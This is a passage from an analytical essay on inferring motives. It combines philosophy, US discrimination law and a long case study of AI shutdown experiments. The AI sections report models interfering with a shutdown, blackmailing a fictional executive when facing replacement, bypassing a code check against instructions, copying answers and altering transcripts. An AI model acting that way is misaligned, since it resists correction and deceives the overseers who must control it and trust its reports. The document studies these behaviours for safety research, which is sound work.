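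Changing an internal state can also mislead researchers. A large change may put a model into a condition it would never reach by itself, and a change meant for one state may affect others. If suppressing a state makes no difference, the choice may have had more than one sufficient cause. Researchers can guard against some of these errors by making changes of different sizes, suppressing states together as well as separately, and comparing the results with those of equally large changes elsewhere in the model.

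Internal evidence may also help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, that several descriptions of an agent can fit everything it would ever do. A shopkeeper who follows a fixed rule about prices and one who works out what each price would earn him could behave identically, but we might see the difference inside them. It would be harder to rule out a shopkeeper who always picks the price he likes least. If we found a quantity inside a shopkeeper that was always highest for the price he chose, it could measure how much he liked that price or how much he hated it. To call it liking, we would still have to assume that he tends to choose what he likes.

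## A worked case: why language models interfered with a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The shutdown would leave the task unfinished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

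*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed greatly in how often they interfered with the shutdown, but some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when the researchers had told them not to.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference to how often the models interfered. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, each interfered in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the message added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this cut the task short, it still interfered in 67 per cent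 of trials. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message said that the instruction to allow the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

The 97 per cent figure probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Models obeyed the instruction less often there, which surprised the researchers.

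### Four candidate motives

A model might have interfered to preserve itself, because it aims to keep running regardless of its task. It might have wanted to finish the task, which it couldn't do once the machine was off. It might have been trying to do what the user wanted, but been unsure whether the user cared more about the maths problems or the shutdown. Or it might have thought the message was part of a puzzle. The problems were easy and the message was dramatic, so a model could suspect that the real challenge was to get past the shutdown.

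More than one of the explanations could be true, because self-preservation and finishing the task are aims, while the other two concern what the model believed the user wanted. For example, a model might have interfered to finish the task because it believed the shutdown was a hurdle the user had set. Researchers can still use tests to tell the explanations apart.

### Changing the instructions and the timing

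Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such tests on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, using its own version of Palisade's set-up. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each test and counted how often the model complied at once by asking for the next problem despite the message. The table shows the compliance to expect under three of the motives, assuming that self-preservation or the wish to finish is strong enough to outweigh an instruction.

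| Test | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Unsure which instruction comes first | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown partway through, no warning | Low | Low | Low | 7% |
| User warns of the shutdown and says to allow it | Low | Low | Higher | 84% |
| User says that the shutdown comes before everything else | Low | Low | Full | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will also replace this one | Lowest | Low | Full | 100% |
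| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | Low | Full | Full | 100% |

The first test doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a model that is unsure what to do will hesitate, and the team counted hesitation as a failure to comply. Only uncertainty about the instructions predicts every result in the other four tests. This explanation also fits Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete the task, or at least to keep the work it had done.

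The team had revised its instructions after reading Gemini's reasoning, so the new wording might have worked only on that model. To check, the team ran the last three tests on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 500 episodes each. Both models complied every time.

The rise from 84 to 100 per cent is hard to interpret because the team changed two things at once. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown, so the new instructions also told it to keep asking for problems. Some of the improvement may come from episodes in which the model was already willing to shut down but hadn't known how.

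The team also looked for signs that Gemini saw the situation as a puzzle. Without a warning, 33 per cent of the episodes in which it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown was part of the challenge. With a warning, this share rose to 89 per cent, but there were far fewer failures overall. Failures that included this suspicion fell from about 307 to about 142, while those that didn't fell from about 623 to about 18. The warning seems to have prevented nearly all the failures except those in which the model suspected a trick, perhaps because such a model can see the warning as part of the trick too.

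This evidence is weaker than the tests because Gemini itself sorted the reasoning, although people checked a sample, and because a chain of thought can include something that had no effect on the choice. To test the puzzle explanation directly, researchers could keep the instructions the same and make the scene duller, with harder problems and a routine maintenance notice. If a model interferes because it suspects a puzzle, it should then interfere less often.

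### Why the two teams' figures differ

Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it managed to answer further problems. The DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including handing in the answers early, saving them, or looking around before complying. So although Gemini complied immediately in only 7 per cent of episodes, it didn't necessarily interfere with the shutdown in the other 93 per cent.

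The two teams also used different instructions. Palisade had also tried to make its instructions clearer, but some models still interfered. In the DeepMind team's set-up, Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than the DeepMind team's. The teams also tested different models, and the DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, which had interfered most often after the user told it not to.

Palisade Research's and the DeepMind team's explanations are closer than one would expect from their figures. Palisade writes in *Help keep AI under human control* that it was testing whether models would resist a shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, and that it thinks current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. It did not claim to have found a wish to survive for its own sake. The DeepMind team thinks a mild preference of that kind is possible, but that the set-up is too sensitive to wording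 to measure it.

Palisade and the DeepMind team disagree more about how reassuring the explanation is. As Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports, Palisade points out that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. The DeepMind team accepts that such conflicts can cause harm, but classes the risk as one of accidents. It doesn't claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

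Thorstad thinks the experiments provide little evidence that future systems would resist a shutdown when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. He argues that the experiments used a single harmless task, that clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and that the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. The last point holds only for trials in which the user had asked for compliance. Without that request, three models interfered about nine times in ten, and an operator who needs to stop a system in a hurry may not have thought to include the request.

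### Whether self-preservation was absent or only outweighed

Some critics of the DeepMind team's conclusion object that obedience doesn't show that a model has no wish to keep running. A soldier who obeys an order to hold a dangerous position may badly want to live. Similarly, a model that shuts down when the user insists may still prefer to stay on, but give that preference less weight than the instruction.

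The objection is right about the tests in which the user said the shutdown took priority. A model would comply if it had no preference for staying on, or if that preference was weaker than its tendency to obey. Telling the model about its replacement raised the stakes, but if the model suspected a test, it may not have believed that the shutdown would have real consequences.

Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is a better test, since the model no longer has a task to protect. But the model still had an instruction to shut down, so obedience could have outweighed self-preservation here too. A perfect score also does not mean that the model would never resist. If it resisted in 0.3 per cent of such episodes, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 episodes would contain no resistance.

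To detect a weak preference, researchers would have to remove the instruction. They could offer the model two equally convenient ways to submit its finished answers, one of which would shut the machine down afterwards, and vary which option came first. A model with no preference should choose each about half the time. If it avoided the shutdown more than half the time, the researchers would still have to check whether it had merely learned from its training text that people usually leave machines running.

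A second objection is that self-preservation and finishing the task aren't competing explanations, because a model may preserve itself in order to finish. They would then be nested reasons, like the policymaker's reasons for her tariff. The DeepMind team's tests count against self-preservation only as an end in itself. A model that stays on just to finish its work should shut down once the work is done, and all three models did.

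The distinction matters for predicting what models will do in other situations. Critics point out that nearly any task is easier for a system that is still running, so models could come to resist shutdowns in many tasks without any lasting wish to survive. The opposite view is that if the aim comes from the user's instructions, the user can also limit it by saying that a shutdown takes precedence. Researchers could learn more by repeating the tests on a model whose aim comes from its training. If that model still complied whenever the user put the shutdown first, we would have more reason to think that users can limit such aims.

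A model might also interfere without considering what this would achieve, simply because it is continuing the scene the way such scenes usually go. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports experiments that varied how effective a forbidden action would be. An agent that acts for the sake of the result should be less inclined to act if the action won't work, but changing the action's effectiveness had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers take this as some evidence that such behaviour depends less on consequences than on striking features of the story, though they don't know whether the models believed what the prompts implied about the action's effectiveness.

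The best-supported explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini interfered with the shutdown is that they were trying to complete a task they thought the user still wanted. The tests are strong evidence against a desire to keep running that would override a clear instruction, but almost no evidence against a weaker desire.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain as uncertainty about whether the shutdown or the task took priority. It interfered in 67 per cent of trials in which the user had told it to allow the shutdown even if that left the task unfinished. Either a strong drive to finish the task or self-preservation could explain this. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task would distinguish between the two explanations for Grok 4 too.

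### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on the leading models of mid-2026. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a related demonstration in which a language model controlled a robot. Resistance was again less common with explicit instructions to allow a shutdown, but it still occurred in simulated trials.

In a related experiment, models that faced replacement blackmailed a fictional executive over an affair. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing this in the original scenarios. That progress doesn't show whether training removed the motive or taught the models not to act on it in similar scenarios.

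*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay, collects evidence about the motive. In one blackmail scenario, the prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers deleted this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the executive in 18 per cent of trials, down from 86 per cent. Another group found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail. The essay also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than the one in the shutdown tests, often treats test scenarios as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

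### Forming hypotheses and testing them

*Model Forensics*, a 2026 paper first called *Model Incrimination*, turns this kind of investigation into a general procedure. The researchers read a model's chain of thought to find possible explanations for something worrying it has done, then change the prompt or the surroundings to test them. They don't assume the chain of thought is faithful, since they use it only to suggest what to test. They tried the procedure in six environments and, because they had no independent record of the models' reasons, relied on agreement among several different tests.

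*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one case, in which researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes. The check blocked the changes because the library already contained many errors. Kimi was supposed to fix them, but in 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

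Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised anyone else not to fix the errors, which it sometimes should have done if it mistakenly believed that it shouldn't fix them itself. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding work.

The researchers found it harder to tell whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew it had done wrong to prefer a narrow review. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly. But it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or known it had done wrong and been unwilling to hide it. They call this an absence of evidence and say they could easily be wrong.

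A case described by Aditya and Gerson shows why testing one factor at a time can mislead. They asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi revealed its concerns in the email. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35 per cent, a much larger drop than any other single change produced. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several possible motives together. The motive that Kimi cited most often was not the one with the largest effect.

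The recipient also affected how often Kimi revealed its concerns. It did so in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but in only 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. We would not expect such differences if ethical concern were the model's only reason. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also influenced the model.

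The procedure works only if its tests can distinguish between the possible motives. In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write instructions that would make a weaker model better at maths in general. Kimi often copied in the answers to the practice problems. When the researchers made it note after every step whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They conclude that it had shown poor judgement and had not been trying to cheat. But a student who was cheating on purpose might also stop if he had to write down after every question whether he was cheating, so the result doesn't show which motive Kimi had.

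*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The cases show that such explanations are common enough to look for, but they were chosen to make that point, so we can't use them to estimate how likely the next case is to be benign. The paper also uses "benign" broadly. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was so eager to complete the user's task that it took risks the user would not have approved of.

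Investigators may also have to work from unreliable records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators inferred a group of AI agents' motive from transcripts, though the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of them.

### A lesson from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught 132 signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This could have been a new phrase for the swan or separate signs for the water and the bird, and nobody had worked out how often such pairs would occur by chance.

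The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. He then recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest utterance, of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. He could have learned that signing a lot brings food, without learning any grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think studies of scheming rely too heavily on striking examples, lack control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in mental terms without justification. They consider the shutdown experiments a case of a model wavering between contradictory instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

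When they wrote this, they could cite only Palisade's posts on social media. The later paper reports over 100,000 trials and has passed peer review, so the complaint about anecdotes no longer applies to it. The complaint about controls is still partly right. The DeepMind team varied the instructions and the timing, but every test included a shutdown. Researchers could keep the maths problems and have the message announce a change to a spelling exercise instead. If models interfered with that change just as often, their behaviour would not be specific to shutdown. If they interfered less, researchers would need to explain why models interfere more with a shutdown.

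The warning about mental terms applies to reassuring explanations as well as alarming ones. Calling a model "confused" about its instructions or "lazy" about fixing errors attributes a mind to it just as much as saying it "resists". Summerfield and colleagues accept that such words are hard to avoid, but ask researchers to justify them. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. The comparison doesn't explain which roles a model will take on when nobody has asked it to, so an investigator would still need to find that out.

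*If we had a misalignment warning shot* deals with the problem by defining motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour in many contexts. On this definition, researchers can call Kimi lazy without claiming that it feels reluctant to work, but they need evidence from other tasks. If Kimi took no more shortcuts on long translations than on short ones, they could say only that it tends to work around software errors when there are many.

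## Deciding between one reason, several and none

An investigator may by now have several kinds of evidence about a choice: what the agent said, what it did when the situation changed, what it stood to gain, and perhaps what happened inside it. She has to decide how far these support one another and state a conclusion no stronger than the evidence justifies.

### Combining the evidence

O'Mahoney recommends preferring the reason that explains the widest variety of evidence, and trusting it more when the pieces of evidence are unrelated. Philosophers of science call this rule consilience. A reason that fits an agent's statements, other actions and circumstances is better supported than one that fits only the agent's circumstances. The same applies within one kind of evidence. A reason that fits what a politician told both his allies and his opponents is better supported than one that fits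 only what he told his opponents.

O'Mahoney's example is David Broockman's study of the fight over Medicare, the American health programme for the elderly. An earlier study had concluded that business groups supported a version of Medicare, because a letter gave reasons for industry to back an alternative to the current bill. Broockman compared the letter with statements made in other situations, including some from before the Democrats' landslide victory in 1964. These showed that business groups opposed Medicare outright and had offered the alternative to weaken the bill. John Byrnes, a leading Republican congressman, had also proposed an alternative. His writings to other Republicans suggest that he expected Congress to reject it and proposed it so the party could say it had nothing against healthcare for the old. The letter fits both accounts, but only Broockman's also fits the other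 statements.

Several pieces of evidence can look independent when they aren't. Suppose a factory manager dismisses a machine operator, and three of her colleagues tell her lawyer that he did it because he didn't want a woman on his crew. The lawyer starts out thinking this is as likely as not, and assumes a colleague is three times as likely to say it if it is true. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and raise it to 96 per cent. But if all three colleagues heard the story from the same foreman and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the lawyer has only the foreman's word, and the probability is still 75 per cent. If the foreman was guessing, the lawyer has learned nothing, so the lawyer should ask each of the colleagues how they know.

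The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If the model could reread its chain of thought before explaining its choice, an explanation that agrees with the chain of thought adds little evidence about its reasons.

Even varied and independent evidence may fit more than one motive. When Bill Clinton sent troops to Haiti in 1994, he said he wanted to restore democracy there. The historian Philippe Girard doubts this, partly because the United States did nothing similar in other countries. It had also accepted a fraudulent election in the Dominican Republic in return for Dominican help with an embargo on Haiti. This is evidence that Clinton was not devoted to democracy in general, but it is much weaker evidence against the reason he gave, because a president who particularly wanted democracy in Haiti might well have overlooked the Dominican fraud to make the embargo work.

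### How courts expose a pretext

Judges have to rule for one side, so they can't leave a question open as a historian can. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat workers worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American judges therefore often have to rule on employers' motives, though few employers admit to discriminating.

The best-known method for such cases comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a black mechanic, was laid off by an aircraft company in 1964. He protested that its treatment of black workers was racist, and he and other activists stalled their cars on the roads to its plant to block the morning shift. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied. It turned him down and gave the protests as its reason.

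The Court set out three steps. Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied for a job he was qualified to do, that the company had rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. This proof ruled out two common innocent explanations for a rejection, that the applicant couldn't do the job or that there was no job. The company then had to state a legitimate reason, and the blockade counted as one. Finally, Green had to have a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

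The Court thought it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. If the company objected to the blockade, it should have refused those workers too, but if it objected to Green's race, it might have taken them back. A worker can therefore use the employer's past decisions to help distinguish between the two reasons. The Court also mentioned how the company had treated Green when he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful protests, and its general record with minority workers. It warned that general figures might not settle why the company had rejected Green.

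O'Mahoney says we should believe a stated reason unless we have specific grounds for doubt, on the old principle that nobody lies without a motive. The third step is similar, since it leaves the worker to supply the grounds for doubt. But an employer facing a lawsuit always has a motive to lie, so the principle gives us little reason to believe the employer.

### When the employer had both motives

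The three steps work best if the employer's stated reason is either true or a cover. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the stated reason seemed to be true but incomplete. The accounting firm had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. Its partners complained that she was harsh and impatient with staff, and the trial judge found that they hadn't invented these complaints. But one partner had called her "macho", another had recommended charm school, and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The judge found that sexual stereotypes had influenced some of the partners' remarks.

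Six of the nine justices agreed on a rule for such cases. If the worker shows that her sex played a motivating or substantial part in the decision, the employer is liable unless it proves that it would have made the same decision if it had not considered her sex.

Four of the six justices said that a motive plays a motivating part if the employer would include it in a truthful answer when asked for its reasons at the moment of decision. This definition allows for employers who lie, but it fails when people are mistaken about their own reasons. Hopkins's partners could have answered honestly and still left out her sex, just as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

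Congress changed the rule in 1991. A worker now wins under Title VII if she shows that her sex was "a motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if there were others. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but the court can't award her damages or give her the job back.

Age discrimination comes under a separate law, which Congress didn't change in the same way. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), a 54-year-old manager sued after his employer gave many of his responsibilities to a woman in her early forties. A jury found for him after the trial judge told it to ask whether age had been a motivating factor. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a worker who complains of age discrimination must instead pass the but-for test, by proving that the employer would have acted differently had it not been for his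 age. The employer never has to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless of his age.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) explains the but-for test, which workers can still use under Title VII. A decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the Court described the test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. If an employer sacks a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause. The Court concluded that sacking someone for being gay is sex discrimination.

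This comparison doesn't show that sex was the employer's motivating reason, since he may have thought only about homosexuality. The result also depends on what we keep the same. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that the comparison changes both sex and sexual orientation, because the man is gay and the woman isn't. If we compared him with a lesbian instead, the employer might sack both. Economists have a similar problem with Sen's dinner guest, whose choices look consistent or inconsistent depending on how we describe the apple.

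### One dismissal under four tests

Now suppose we know all of the motives Anna's manager had for dismissing her. She had been late ten times, and he would have dismissed any worker for that. He also didn't want a woman on his crew and would have dismissed her for that even if she had never been late. Both motives influenced his decision, and either alone would have been enough. The table shows how she would fare in court if the court knew all this.

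| Test | What the court asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext (1973) | Was lateness a cover for the real reason? | Anna loses if she has to disprove lateness, because it was a real reason |
| *Price Waterhouse* (1989) | Did her sex play a part, and would he have dismissed her anyway? | She loses, because the answer to both is yes |
| Motivating factor (1991) | Did her sex play a part? | She wins, but gets neither damages nor her job |
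| But-for | Would he have kept her if she had been a man? | She loses, because he would have dismissed a man for being late |

The but-for test doesn't identify lateness as a cause either. If Anna had been punctual, her employer would have dismissed her for being a woman. He would have kept her only if she had been both punctual and a man. As with Kant's merchant, the test identifies neither motive as a cause, although each was enough on its own.

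In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, four justices imagined two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, so by that test neither force moves the object. The justices thought this result absurd. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited an older case in which a fire that a railway had carelessly started joined another fire. The railway had to prove that its own fire hadn't caused the damage. This rule settles who loses if nobody can prove what caused the damage, but not which fire burned the property.

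Some legal theorists use a different test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result. Anna's lateness and the manager's rule about lateness were together enough for her dismissal, and the rule alone would not have been. The same is true of her sex when combined with his prejudice. Her lateness and her sex therefore both count as causes, which seems right.

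But the investigator also has to show that both motives contributed to the dismissal. Suppose that the personnel office automatically dismisses anyone who has been late ten times, and sent Anna's letter before the manager had thought about her. Otherwise, he would have dismissed her the next day for being a woman. The answers to our what-if questions are the same as before, even though her sex played no part this time: she would have lost her job if she had been punctual, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been both.

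To tell these cases apart, we need to know who made the decision, when, and with what information. A draft of the dismissal letter dated before Anna was ever late would be very informative. The four justices were right to ask about the moment of decision for this purpose, even if their imaginary interview with the employer is a poor way to learn about it.

### Where American law stands in 2026

Judges still usually use the McDonnell Douglas steps to decide, before trial, whether there is enough evidence for a jury to hear one of these claims. But according to the National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026), more and more judges want to abandon the steps. In 2025 Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the steps have no basis in the text of Title VII and have proved hard to apply. In August 2026 a federal appeals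 court applied them because its precedents required it to, though two of its judges called them wrong.

The Supreme Court refused to reconsider the steps in January 2026 and again on 5 October. Elletson (2026), in *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*, reports another refusal on 19 October. A refusal to hear a case isn't a ruling that the lower court was right. One of the cases refused on 5 October raised Anna's problem, which the Court left unanswered. Mondaq's *Potential Castaway (Part 2)* explains that the worker had asked whether he must disprove his employer's reason when Title VII allows for more than one motivating factor.

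Some lower courts have already become more flexible. Mondaq's *Beyond Burden Shifting* describes a December 2025 decision in which an appeals court held that a worker who can't prove pretext may still get a trial. The judge must also consider whether all the evidence together forms a "convincing mosaic" of discrimination. This is close to O'Mahoney's consilience. Anna couldn't show that her lateness was a pretext, but she might show that the manager had made remarks about women and had dismissed other women who were punctual.

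### Whether there is always a fact to find

We stipulated the manager's motives. An investigator looking for a real manager's motives assumes that they exist. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a claim about someone's motive true.

On Davidson's account, the agent's reason is the one that caused the action, so there is a fact about it even if nobody can discover it. But a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. Brewer discusses Davidson's own example of an exhausted climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding her partner on a rope. She realises that she could let go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens. Her desire and belief caused her to drop him, but she didn't drop him for that reason. Davidson admitted that he couldn't say exactly how a reason must cause an action for the agent to have acted on it. This leaves his account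 incomplete, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about the agent's reason.

Some agents choose differently when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. On Davidson's view, each of these choices can have its own reason. The wording may have brought one consideration to mind instead of another, or it may have changed the choice without giving the agent any reason, as position did with the stockings. An investigator would have to study each choice separately, because what moved the agent once may not move it again.

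In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can truly attribute beliefs and desires to an agent to the extent that they capture a real pattern in its behaviour, one that lets us predict what it will do without tracking every detail of its workings. In an earlier example of his, a critic says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. No line of its code contains that rule, but the remark describes how the program plays. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

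This view is harder to apply to a single choice. Anna's manager dismisses people for being late and for being women, and her dismissal fits both of these real patterns. The patterns don't show whether he or the personnel office acted first. Dennett could count the date of the letter as part of a larger pattern, but the date matters to us because it shows which motive caused the dismissal.

Dennett's view gives a clear test for an agent that is sensitive to wording. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of formal and casual requests, and chooses supplier A in 90 per cent of the formal ones and supplier B in 90 per cent of the casual ones. If we say it prefers A, we predict its choices correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance. If we say it chooses A when the request is formal and B when it is casual, we are right 90 per cent of the time, so its choices follow a real pattern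 even though it doesn't prefer either supplier overall.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that stating a motive partly means interpreting the action. Heuer's *Motives and Interpretations* explains how Waismann used a scene from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov tries to tell his friend Sonya why he murdered a pawnbroker. He considers hunger and his mother's poverty, a wish to prove himself a Napoleon, money, a wish to dare something for his own sake, and the devil. Each would make sense of the murder, but none satisfies him, even though he is trying to be honest.

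Waismann lists eight motives for writing his own essay, including ambition, curiosity and weak willpower. But he recalls no decision to write it, and says he was aware of none of these motives when he began, except perhaps curiosity about where his ideas would lead. He thinks he can still call them his motives because he knows from experience what sort of thing moves him.

Heuer asks what makes one interpretation right. When Raskolnikov rejects an answer, he seems to think it is false, which suggests that another answer could be true. If we choose between interpretations by what we know of ourselves, we need to explain how we learned it, if not from the motives of our past actions. She suggests that the best interpretation might be the one that makes sense of more of what a person does, which would bring Waismann's view close to O'Mahoney's. Waismann's view is also least plausible for simple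 actions. For example, Heuer has no doubt that she turns out the light because she is tired and wants to sleep.

Waismann's method has little evidence to draw on when an agent's choices change with the wording. If the agent has no settled character, its past choices can't help us decide between interpretations of the latest one. We may find several motives that make sense of the choice but have no grounds for calling any one of them the agent's own.

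In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that we have no store of hidden beliefs and motives, and that we make up our reasons when someone asks for them. Carruthers thinks we can misinterpret mental states we really have, whereas Chater thinks there is often no such state to misinterpret. Chater relies partly on experiments on choice blindness, in which people readily explained choices they hadn't made.

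But someone who invents an explanation afterwards may still have had a reason when she chose. Chater's view also doesn't easily explain the study by Morris and colleagues, in which people weighed the features of homes consistently and could largely report the weights. Chater can reply that people stay consistent by following their own precedents. If so, memories of past choices, which existed before the question was asked, help to explain the answer.

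Chater would expect small changes in a question's wording to change the answer, because he thinks people improvise a new answer each time they are asked. If he is right about an agent, asking for its reason may lead it to form one it didn't have before. If it then gives the same answer twice, it may only be remembering what it said the first time.

The recruiter from earlier can investigate such an agent without first deciding who is right. She could ask the model to compare Priya and Tom in 20 different wordings, many times each. Suppose Priya usually comes first in 11 of them. The model has no stable preference between the two, but it might still have a stable reason. To test this, the recruiter could give Tom as much experience as Priya and repeat the comparisons. If Priya now usually comes first in only 3 wordings, and isn't chosen more often in any of them, her extra experience counted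 in her favour throughout, and the wording affects something else. But if the change hurts Priya in some wordings and helps her just as much in others, the model doesn't consistently value experience.

### Wording the verdict

An investigator should attribute a choice to one motive only if three conditions hold. Removing that motive would change the choice. Rival motives, including habit and imitation, would have led to something different from what she observed. Evidence from the occasion itself shows that the motive affected the choice. For example, she might conclude that Anna's manager dismissed Anna for being late if he had kept punctual women, had dismissed men who were late as often as Anna, and had started the dismissal letter only after the tenth time Anna was late. The investigator also needs a higher standard of proof than a civil court, where a claim succeeds if it is slightly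 more likely than not to be true. If she is 51 per cent sure of a motive, she should give that figure and not call the motive established.

Excluding a motive takes less evidence than establishing one. An investigator needs only one good test in which the motive would have led to something that didn't happen, and she doesn't need a complete list of the other possible motives. Silence can also be evidence against a motive. O'Mahoney describes Alan Jacobs's argument that German officials who designed a public pension scheme in 1889 never considered that later governments might misuse its funds. Nobody mentioned the danger in several discussions of the scheme where anyone worried about it would have had good reason to raise it. An investigator who excludes a motive should report how strong it would have had to be for the test to detect it. The shutdown experiments, for instance, could not have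 detected a weak wish to keep running.

To conclude that an agent acted from mixed motives, an investigator needs evidence for each motive. It isn't enough that the agent had two motives and the investigator can't choose between them. If both were necessary, removing either should change the choice. If each was sufficient, the investigator has to test each without the other, for example by finding out how the manager treated punctual women and men who were late. She then needs evidence that both motives influenced this particular choice.

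Dividing responsibility between motives by percentage makes sense only when their effects add up. In Anna's case, removing either one alone makes no difference, so each would get 0%. If the manager had needed both motives to dismiss her, removing either would have saved her job, so each would get 100%.

Failing to find a stable motive isn't enough to show that an agent has none. Showing that takes evidence of its own, usually from many choices. The investigator has to show that the choices vary when nothing relevant has changed, that no candidate motive predicts them across different wordings, and that her tests were large enough to detect a motive that did. She can seldom show this for a choice that a person made only once. For example, someone who gives five explanations for a murder he committed may have had no single motive, or may have had one that he can't face.

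If the remaining motives predict everything the observer has seen about equally well, the question is undecided. She should name those motives and say what evidence would distinguish them. In Anna's case, she might write that the manager acted because of Anna's lateness, her sex or both, and that his records on punctual women would help to decide. If the people involved died long ago, the records that would have decided the question may no longer exist, and she should say that too.
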